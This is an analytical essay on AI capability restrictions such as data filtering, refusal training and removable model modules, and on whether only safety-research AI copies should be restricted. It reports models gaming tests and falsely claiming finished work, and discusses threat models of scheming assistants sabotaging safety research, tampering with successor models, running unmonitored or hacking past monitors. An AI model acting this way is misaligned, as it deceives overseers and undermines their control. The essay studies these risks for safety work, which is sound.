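# Restricting only the AI copies that do safety research

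## What a capability restriction is and which copies can carry it

A capability restriction is any measure that makes an AI model unable, or less able, to do certain things. A developer might keep texts on virology out of a model's training data, train the model to refuse requests for malware, or cut off its access to the internet. Most discussion of such measures is about how much the public should be able to get out of a powerful model. But developers also run models for their own staff, some of whom research AI safety. A developer could sell an unrestricted model to its customers while giving its own safety researchers a restricted one. No developer appears to have announced that policy, but parts of it have been proposed or tested in experiments, and companies already offer several versions of one model.

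### One model, many copies

A large language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's software adjusts the weights over a vast collection of documents until the model predicts text well. Post-training is a shorter round of training, on chosen examples and on ratings of the model's answers, that turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer can load the resulting file of weights onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running instance that the developer assigns to a user or a task is a copy.

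Copies with the same weights can still behave quite differently, because the developer controls more than the weights. It writes standing instructions for a copy, connects the copy to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, filters the requests it receives and the answers it gives, and decides which actions it may take without a person's approval. The developer can also train some copies further, which makes their weights slightly different from the rest.

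Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did most of this with a single model in September 2026. It released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos's are looser in those fields. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also existed during training, and Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

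Copies can also differ by assignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a closed-off workspace, access to a shared forum, storage for code and a server that scored its ideas. Only the opening prompt varied. One copy's prompt pointed it towards tools for inspecting a model's internals, for example, and another's towards reweighting the training data. Without the varied prompts, the copies soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

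### Three places to put a restriction

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts restrictions by whether the developer applies them to the training data, during later training, or to the system around the finished model.

At the level of data, the developer removes documents before the model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing this with texts related to biological threats, using a blocklist to flag suspect documents and a small classifier (a model that only sorts text into categories) to review them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some cruder filtering as part of their safety process. Knowing what to remove is difficult. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the developer has to find nearly every document that gives rise to the ability, that nobody yet has a reliable way to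 trace an ability to particular documents, and that a mistake means training again.

Refusal training is the standard example of a restriction added in later training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests. As an unintended side effect, the model also tends to refuse harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

The last place to put a restriction is the system around the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added software that detects certain requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead. Limits on a copy's tools and permissions are also restrictions of this kind. For example, a copy that cannot run code can describe an experiment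 but cannot carry it out.

Two kinds of restricted model matter most for safety research. A filtered variant is a model whose developer has removed a body of dangerous knowledge from its training data, weights or answers. A non-agentic variant answers questions or estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals or carry out multi-step actions. Removing a model's tools, such as a web browser, only partly makes it non-agentic, because a model with a strong tendency to plan keeps that tendency without them.

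### Lacking an ability and withholding it

When a model gives no useful answer to a question about how to culture a dangerous virus, its weights may lack the knowledge, or training or a filter may be keeping the knowledge out of its answer. These cases look the same from the outside. Siddiqui and colleagues call them removal and suppression, and warn that current tests often miss dormant abilities.

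Refusal training and output filters suppress a capability. They restrict what the model outputs but leave the underlying ability intact, so a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") may still bring it out (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). Data filtering comes closest to removal, since the model never saw the material. Unlearning falls between suppression and removal. The developer runs extra training on a finished model to erase something it has learned, but a little further training on the erased subject can quickly restore the ability.

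That last observation can also serve as a test. Roland and colleagues take a model that supposedly lacks an ability, train it on 512 text sequences from the missing subject (roughly half a million tokens, or word fragments), and measure how much of the ability returns. If the ability was only dormant, much of it returns. Even a filtered model would probably recover some of it given far more data, and Siddiqui and colleagues add that a capable model may reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless facts. Lacking an ability is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how much work it would take to get the ability back.

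The difference between a withheld ability and an absent one also affects what it costs a developer to give different teams different copies. The developer can restore a withheld ability by changing the safeguards, which is how one set of weights can serve as both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that filtering out an ability instead produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, and that a version with a different set needs its own training run, at a cost Anthropic calls prohibitive for the largest models.

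Other methods require less compute. In what Roland and colleagues call model branching, the developer trains a base model on filtered data and then gives separate branches extra training on the sensitive subjects. The copies that do safety research would use the base model, and all other copies would use a branch. Roland and colleagues propose a different method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which puts small removable compartments inside the network. When a batch of training text concerns virology, the virology compartment always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns little or nothing from it, depending on the settings. Deleting the compartment after training removes most of the ability. With compartments for four sensitive subjects, each kept or deleted, one training run gives sixteen configurations.

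GRAM would suit a developer that wanted to restrict only one team's copies, but it is early work. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic, whose staff collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. For now, the easy way to give one team weaker copies is to withhold abilities through refusals, filters and permissions.

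### Safety work, capabilities work and the alignment tax

Safety work is research and testing intended to make AI systems do what people want and to check whether they do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal, describes it as studying and managing the risks of the systems companies are building, and notes that some of it needs a lot of computing power. Capabilities work is research and engineering intended to make AI systems more able. Alignment is the part of safety work that deals with what a model is disposed to do, and a developer's alignment team is the group that works on it.

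Alignment teams now use AI models as research assistants. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 worked on how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach. After five more days and about $18,000, the copies had closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The researchers had also picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems do not have.

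*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) was closer to everyday alignment work. The assistants tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and repeated the process. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. It sees the assistants as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

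In both studies, the assistants had to run code and train models repeatedly. A copy without permission to act could have suggested the same methods, but a person or another program would have had to test them.

If a restriction makes such an assistant worse, the loss is a form of alignment tax. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines the term as whatever extra money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance it takes to make sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance. Researchers use the term widely, but Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, could find no mathematical definition of it. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the lost performance comes from restricting what models can do, and little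 of it from making them follow people's intentions. Their main support for this is that over-cautious refusals seem to come from the guardrails. If they are right, the tax depends mostly on which abilities the developer restricts and in which copies.

### Three arrangements at one developer

An invented company, Larkmoor, has trained one powerful model. Its sales arm rents copies to customers, its capabilities team uses copies to help build the next model, and its alignment team uses copies to study whether both models behave as intended. Larkmoor's managers decide that some abilities are dangerous enough to restrict, and they must choose which copies will carry the restriction.

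| Arrangement | Customers' copies | Capabilities team's copies | Alignment team's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only restriction | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Across-the-board restriction | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Public-only restriction | Restricted, except for selected users | Unrestricted | Unrestricted, if Larkmoor selects the team |

Under an across-the-board restriction, Larkmoor gives up the same abilities in its products and in its own laboratories. Under a public-only restriction, it keeps the full model for selected users, who may include safety researchers inside or outside the company. A programme that gives vetted outsiders a less restricted model is called trusted access, and Anthropic's handling of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a working example. A safety-only restriction reverses this by giving the full model to any paying customer but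 not to the alignment team.

Under the principle of least privilege in computer security, a user should have only the permissions that a task requires. Roland and colleagues cite it in favor of giving different users different versions of a model. The principle supports restricting Larkmoor's copies by task, but restricting every copy in the alignment team and none elsewhere would need a further reason specific to safety research. An alignment researcher who studies sycophancy has no obvious need for a model that can design a virus, but neither do most of Larkmoor's customers, and a colleague who tests whether the model would help a bioterrorist may need one.

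Whatever that reason is, Larkmoor would have to weigh it against the drawbacks. It would need to know how large the alignment tax is when only the alignment team's copies are restricted, and who bears it, given that customers still get the full product. It would also need to know whether safety work falls behind capabilities work when the capabilities team's assistants keep every ability that the alignment team's have lost.

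## Why restrict the copies that do safety research

No developer or author appears to have proposed a safety-only restriction as such. Several come close, though, and a defender of the policy could build a case from what they say. The case needs four premises:

1. AI systems that do safety research work close to the training and testing of later models, and people struggle to detect their errors.
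2. Some abilities make these systems more dangerous without making them much better at the research.
3. A developer can remove those abilities and leave the useful ones in place.
4. Removing them lowers the total risk, even while unrestricted copies run elsewhere.

If Larkmoor accepted only the first three, it would know how to build a safer research assistant but would have no reason to think that a few safer assistants among thousands of unrestricted copies make anyone safer.

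### Errors that reviewers miss

Larkmoor's alignment team would use its copies partly to find out whether the next model is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how this might work as AI takes over more of the research. Copies of the current model and human researchers study the next model together. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the next model. Copies of that model then help to assess the one after it, so an error in one assessment can affect every later one.

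Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, set sabotage aside by assuming that the assistants are not scheming. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong because much of alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack the clear criteria for success of crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed on others, including many in alignment research.

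Capabilities research is easier to test directly than alignment research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so the researcher has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results would carry over to a powerful model in that position.

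Combining the evidence is a fuzzy task too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper had an even chance of clearing a scheming model by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten papers would clear such a model would be about one in a thousand, but if the papers all rested on the same false assumption, it could be as high as one in two. Assistants that share weights and training are likely to share assumptions.

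Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder for people to spot. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs will also make some errors that a human colleague would rarely make. For example, an assistant might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI systems also produce more research than people can review carefully.

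Current models make plenty of errors, although reviewers still catch many of them fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Automated researchers did very well at training bad behaviour out of models in Anthropic's experiments, but those results do not show how well assistants would do on fuzzier work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers only problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. Its checks for side effects covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a successful method could have damaged some other ability without anyone noticing.

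All this is a good reason to take special care with the alignment team's copies, but a weaker reason to restrict them. The errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues come from flawed human judgement and from training on human approval, and an assistant that knows no virology would make just as many of them. General ability matters more. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable assistants to design more elaborate experiments, which people will find harder to evaluate, and some of the assistants' arguments may be beyond human understanding. This is a reason to use a less capable assistant whose work people can check, unless it makes so many more mistakes that checking is no use.

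### The case for relying on weaker AIs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, February 2026) makes the fullest argument for using less capable AIs in safety work. It looks beyond today's research assistants to a later stage, when a developer might "defer" to AIs by letting them do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny don't think this would be safe, but they think a developer short of time may have no better option. If a developer does defer, they think it should use AIs only slightly above the minimum ability that the work requires, which probably means AIs that think no better than top human experts.

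Their main reason is that they expect more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme, and developers to have more trouble detecting it. People can also oversee a weaker AI more easily on any given task, which makes it easier to train the AI to do what they intend even where they cannot check the result. A weaker AI would have a harder time seizing power if its training had gone wrong, although Greenblatt and Stastny put little hope in recovering from that. And if a developer never trains a stronger AI, thieves cannot steal one, and insiders cannot misuse one or use it to seize power.

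Greenblatt and Stastny mostly dismiss the objection that stronger AIs would finish the safety work sooner. They think that AIs at the level of human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. People would first need at least a few months to work out how to defer to AIs safely, which would delay the work whether the AIs then worked 20 or 500 times as fast. After long study, the first AIs could also decide whether to hand over to more capable ones.

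Greenblatt and Stastny also want developers to strengthen the abilities that safety research depends on, above all messy conceptual research and good judgement where feedback is poor or absent. They would avoid making an AI needlessly superhuman at anything else. This is the closest they come to the idea that some abilities add danger without adding much to the research, but they are not sure that narrow superhuman ability is much of a problem, except that it might make oversight during training harder. They would even welcome extreme strength in a narrow field that helps, such as mathematical proof for a research programme that depends on it.

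None of this supports selling a stronger model alongside a weaker one. Greenblatt and Stastny warn against training more capable models before deferring to weaker ones. They worry that a developer might deploy a model it knows is scheming, and that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep increasing capabilities. Several advantages they see in weaker AIs also disappear once Larkmoor sells the full model. Whichever model the alignment team uses, a thief can steal the full model's weights and an insider can misuse them.

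The remaining advantage is that the alignment team's own assistant may be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Even this advantage depends on how Larkmoor weakens the assistant. If the team uses a smaller model, or one that Larkmoor stopped training earlier, Greenblatt and Stastny's reasoning applies to it fairly directly. If the team uses the full model with refusals and output filters added, any tendency to scheme is still in the weights. Tight permissions would limit the damage a scheming copy could do but would not make it less likely to scheme.

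Unequal copies make clear sense in one role, helping to keep more powerful AIs under control. Greenblatt and Stastny mention the possibility of using weaker, trusted AIs for this. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* includes the same idea in its summary of a plan, self-described as a very rough draft, for a responsible AI company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. Under the plan, AIs help build the company's security systems, but they must either be under control themselves or be too weak to plausibly be scheming. Weakness is therefore a reason to trust an AI in this role. An AI that monitors a stronger model has to be reliable, but it may not need to match that model's abilities.

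The roadmap is less encouraging about research. By default, it would have the company stop increasing general capabilities when its AIs reach the minimum ability needed for deferring to them, and use its lead to make those AIs trustworthy. But it lists exceptions. One, which resembles Larkmoor's situation, is when the company keeps training more capable systems and the safety team can't stop it. The roadmap suggests that the safety team might then have to wait for more capable AIs before it can finish even its basic research. So the advice to rely on weaker assistants may no longer apply in that case.

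Some people doubt that an AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, objects that an AI able to do alignment research would be so capable that people would need to have aligned it already. If so, no restriction could make an assistant both safe and useful, because the abilities that made it useful would also make it dangerous.

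Anthropic's experiments are evidence against a sweeping version of this objection, since the assistants made progress on well-defined problems before anyone had solved alignment. The objection is stronger against the open-ended research that Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, and they partly concede it. If deferring to AIs requires them to learn from scarce data as efficiently as the best human experts, the same AIs could quickly become superhuman in most fields when given far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that the work does not require such efficient learning, but they are not confident.

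### Whether the useful abilities come apart from the dangerous ones

Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs to become able to do all the safety research sooner, relative to when they gain more dangerous abilities. They doubt commercial pressure will do this, because it rewards abilities that a company can measure quickly, which don't include good judgement on questions without clear answers. A developer could instead build training exercises for abilities like this. Forecasting is one candidate, because it calls for judgement under uncertainty and people can later score the answers.

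Others replied in 2026 that the skills AI lacks for alignment research are largely the same ones it lacks for capabilities research. Today's models reason badly about messy conceptual questions, judge evidence poorly and are unreliable where no answer key exists. These weaknesses hold back both an assistant that studies deception and one that designs a new training method. A developer that fixed them to help its alignment team would also speed up its capabilities team.

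Critics add that skills spread beyond the use a developer intends. Training a model on logic problems can improve its scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The instruction to "think step by step" began as an addition to prompts and helped inspire reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A method that makes models better at philosophy might spread in the same way, and another developer could reuse it for any purpose. Even the roadmap, which favours strengthening the abilities that safety work needs, accepts that a decent fraction of such improvements might do more harm than good by raising other capabilities.

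Automated alignment research may also be held back more by a lack of trustworthiness than by a lack of skill. An assistant that is excellent at conceptual research but tells its supervisors what they want to hear is a poor choice for judging whether the next model is safe. If trustworthiness is the main limit, direct work on alignment would help more than better philosophy, with less risk of speeding up everything else. Faster progress in AI would also leave less time for work that more assistants can't speed up, such as negotiating a pause or research in which each step has to wait for the previous one.

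Separating conceptual skill from other abilities should help even if the separation is only partial. Suppose a developer needs assistants with a certain level of conceptual skill. It can train larger models until the skill appears, or it can train the skill directly into a smaller model. Either approach will also improve some other abilities. But successful scheming also takes abilities that have little to do with philosophy, such as reasoning in a form that people cannot read or hiding messages in ordinary text. The smaller model would probably be worse at these, so the developer would get the same conceptual skill with less capacity for deception.

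That answer is reasonable, but the separation helps only if the developer stops increasing capabilities once its assistants are good enough. If the developer instead trains until a fixed date, the extra conceptual skill is added to all the capabilities the models would have gained anyway. Conceptual skill is also dangerous in itself when a misaligned model has not yet reasoned far enough to recognise that its goals conflict with people's, because better reasoning could turn it into a schemer.

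Larkmoor's restriction would instead take abilities away. Removing a body of knowledge is easier than adding judgement without side effects, and experiments with filtered training data suggest that developers can remove knowledge fairly cleanly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions. An assistant that helps decide whether to release the next model arguably performs such a function. The Consensus also warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice, and that unlearning gives up some beneficial uses of whatever it suppresses.

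The abilities Larkmoor can remove most cleanly are mostly not the ones that would make an alignment assistant dangerous. Larkmoor could filter out virology, for example, but few people would worry about the alignment team producing a bioweapon. The worry is that a copy might plant something in the next model or produce a false assessment of it. To do that, a copy would need to understand how training works, write training code well and carry out a long plan. An assistant that runs its own alignment experiments must have all three abilities. Proposals for non-agentic assistants, such as Scientist AI, give up the ability to carry out plans.

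The ability to break into computer systems is a better candidate for removal. It would help a copy escape a closed workspace or switch off the software that monitors it, and most alignment projects don't need it. But a researcher who tests whether the company's monitoring can stop a determined AI needs an assistant that can attack that monitoring. Larkmoor could reasonably remove hacking skills from the copies that work on sycophancy and keep them in the copies that test the monitoring. This would apply the principle of least privilege to each project instead of setting one rule for the whole alignment team.

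### The same model at two desks

Whether any of this lowers the total risk depends on where the danger is. Suppose Larkmoor gives the same unrestricted model to an employee on its alignment team and to a customer it knows little about beyond a credit card number.

Some dangers come from what a model can do, wherever it is used. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus can explain it to a customer as well as to an alignment researcher, and the customer is more worrying because anyone with a credit card can become one. Suppose that Larkmoor runs 100,000 copies for customers and 100 for its alignment team. If every copy carried the same small risk of helping someone make a weapon, restricting the alignment team's copies would remove about 0.1% of the total risk. The real figure would probably be lower, since Larkmoor knows its employees better than its customers.

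Restricting the alignment team's copies also does little to protect against theft. A thief who wants the most capable model will look for the file that holds its weights. If both desks use that file with different filters around it, the restriction makes no difference to the thief. If the alignment team has its own filtered variant, the thief can ignore it and take the full one. The restriction might help Larkmoor a little if only the alignment team had poor security, but then Larkmoor should improve that team's security.

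Other dangers do depend on the job a copy is given. A copy working for a customer sees that customer's documents, while a copy working for a researcher may see the tests that Larkmoor uses on its next model, their results and perhaps some of the training data, and it may have permission to change them. The roadmap's ranking of threats shows how much this access matters. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* ranks AIs that tamper with future models first, AIs that sabotage safety research second, AIs that gain political influence third, and escape from the company's computers only fourth.

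The roadmap puts the risk of an AI altering later models ahead of escape, although escape is the more familiar fear. The roadmap's reasoning is that the most powerful future systems will run in the leading company's own data centres, and that whoever shapes their goals will have the most influence over what happens afterwards. An AI that escaped would leave most of that computing power behind. One that stayed and altered the next model could gain far more, if nobody noticed. The first premise is therefore right. An assistant that works near the training and testing of later models calls for more care than one that drafts a customer's letters.

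The roadmap also describes the danger of a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI manages to run itself unmonitored on the company's own machines. It could then experiment with ways to plant hidden behaviour in the next model, and use one that works. A copy on the alignment team would be closer to those machines than a customer's copy, and hacking skills would help it get onto them. Of the abilities Larkmoor might remove from the alignment team's copies, hacking has the strongest case for being more dangerous there than in a customer's copy.

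But Larkmoor's third desk belongs to the capabilities team, which designs the next model's training and uses copies to write the code and generate some of the data. A copy could tamper with the next model at least as easily from there, and the roadmap ranks this threat first mainly because companies will probably use AIs for that kind of work. A safety-only restriction would leave the capabilities team's copies with all their abilities. If copies of the same model shared a hidden goal, an unrestricted copy on that team could act on it even if the restricted copies at the alignment desk could not.

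Spoiled safety research is the one major danger that arises mainly in the alignment team's work. A scheming assistant could hold back its best ideas or steer researchers away from a discovery that would expose it. Removing its knowledge of viruses or its hacking skills would do little to prevent this, because holding back takes no special knowledge. Using a weaker model would help if weaker models scheme less, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect. But a weaker model might also make more honest mistakes or miss flaws that a stronger one would have found. A flawed safety assessment can lead Larkmoor to release a dangerous model, whether the flaws came from the assistant's dishonesty or its lack of ability.

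This gives a test for the fourth premise. Restricting only the alignment team's copies lowers the total risk if it removes more danger from their work than it adds by making safety research slower or worse. Restricting knowledge of weapons removes very little danger, because the customers' copies still have that knowledge. Restricting the skills that alignment experiments depend on may add a lot of danger, because the research concerns every model that Larkmoor will release. The policy looks best for an ability like hacking, when the project doesn't need that ability and the copies have access to sensitive systems. The capabilities team's copies have that access too, so the same reasoning supports restricting many of them as well.

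## Filtered models as alignment research assistants

Larkmoor could restrict its alignment team's copies by training them on data that leaves out a dangerous subject. The team's loss would depend on how much harmless knowledge the filter also removes and whether the team needs the dangerous subject for its research. Experiments since 2025, mostly in biology, have measured how cleanly filters remove a subject, but none has measured how well a filtered model does research.

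### How a developer filters a training set

*Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the process in unusual detail. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialised text.

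The filter had two stages. In the first, the researchers used another language model to extract a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. They searched every training document for these terms and kept any with fewer than two, about 92% of the web text. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish texts on biological threats from ordinary biology and everything else. It gave each document a probability of being dangerous, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. A page that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens might reach the classifier, but the classifier would keep it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

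The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, removing 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones. The weak version filtered the web documents the same way but used both the blocklist and the classifier on the specialised ones, removing only 4.96% of them. The researchers filled that gap with scientific documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science in the training data about the same.

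*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that the model can learn from the rest of each document. It also reports that developers can still train a model filtered this way to behave well when the missing subject comes up.

Companies also filter training data, but they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies have the resources to filter their data but are too secretive for outsiders to know how much filtering they do.

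### What filtering removes and what it spares

*Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio to test what its filtered models still knew. This multiple-choice test covers biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing among the four options scores about 25%, and the unfiltered model scored 50%. But a model can score 46% just by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One left out any question that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured how probable the model rated each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

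The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but not as low as models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and they kept their knowledge of school and college biology. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless biology questions because those subjects overlap heavily with the dangerous ones, so the results show little about how much legitimate virology the models lost.

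The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers, including the papers behind the test questions. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not very many, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suspect that good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and data cost over $200,000 to make.

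An alignment team probably won't attack its own assistants, but it trains models constantly, and ordinary training can also undo a safeguard. When the researchers trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If Larkmoor wanted a restriction to survive its alignment team's everyday experiments, filtering would be a better choice than a safeguard like circuit breaking.

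Anthropic's own study produced a weaker effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) compared pairs of models trained from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on dangerous questions by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the paper reports as a 33% reduction relative to chance.

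At a threshold that Chen and colleagues chose to balance safety and usefulness, the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier does not always make a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best of their classifiers at spotting dangerous documents in a set of artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They think the artificial examples may have differed too much from real documents.

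### Removable parts in one model

GRAM keeps what a model learns about each sensitive subject in a compartment that the developer can delete. Roland and colleagues, mostly at AE Studio, tested it by deleting compartments and comparing the resulting models with models trained without any data on those subjects.

Their measure compares a model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model does at the end of its training, and a score of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through. In a small trial with children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with that compartment in place, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines with that compartment deleted. Separately filtered models scored 0.99 on the alien stories and 0.65 on the deadline stories.

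A larger trial used real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a compartment again removed the subject about as thoroughly as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. When the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data, the filter let unlabelled texts through, and the filtered models reached 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers think that once a compartment has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

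Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subject. They suspect that small models get most of their skill at predicting virology text from learning general English, while larger models learn more actual virology, which a filter can take away. The larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

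The method is untested in production models, and the researchers don't know whether the compartments would stay separate through post-training. If the compartments did stay separate, Larkmoor could give the people who test for biological danger a model with virology knowledge, and give everyone else a model without it, without paying for a second training run.

### Looking up what the filter removed

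A filtered model can still use knowledge it is given. For *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of papers on biological threats and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer easily from the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made them much less able to use the abstract. But when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the models on the subject, none of the defences worked.

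For this reason, critics doubt that filtering will restrict a capable model much. A model with a web browser can look up what its training data left out. Without one, it may still be able to work out the missing knowledge from general science, as human scientists once did. The developer would then have to train the model not to seek this knowledge, or monitor it for attempts, and a developer that could do either reliably might not need the filter. A researcher at one leading company reported that filtering had not provided enough assurance against misuse there, and expected the problem to get worse as AIs do more research with tools.

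Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people need more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether it had used a crude blocklist or several stages of filtering, and what had replaced the removed documents. In his team's experience, replacing them with more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He expects naive filtering to be imprecise, but he thinks a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing much of its dangerous knowledge. That would be enough for most users, and he suggested a separate dual-use model for the few who need more.

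O'Brien's reply is more convincing about precision than about looking things up. His own team's results support the critics on the second point. A capable model could plausibly re-derive the missing knowledge, but the published experiments used models too small to test this.

This weakness is partly useful to an alignment team, because a researcher whose assistant lacks a fact about a virus can paste the relevant paper into the prompt. But the researcher has to know which paper is relevant, whereas each question in the experiment came with exactly the right abstract. Larkmoor could try to fix the weakness by cutting its alignment assistants off from the web, but then they could no longer search the literature, as Anthropic's automated researchers did before proposing a method.

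### Testing a model for biological danger

The experiments measured how well models answered test questions or predicted text. They did not test whether a filtered model could plan an experiment, find a flaw in one or write up the results. A filtered model could match an otherwise identical unfiltered model on every general test and still be a poor assistant on a project that depends on the subject that was filtered out.

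Suppose Larkmoor's alignment team wants to know whether the next model could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI assistant would write questions, judge the answers and look for ways around the model's safeguards. An assistant with no knowledge of virology could run a multiple-choice test and mark it against a key. It would be much less useful for judging a long answer about how to grow a virus, because it could not tell a working method from a plausible mistake. It might also miss an unusual route to a weapon that no answer key mentions.

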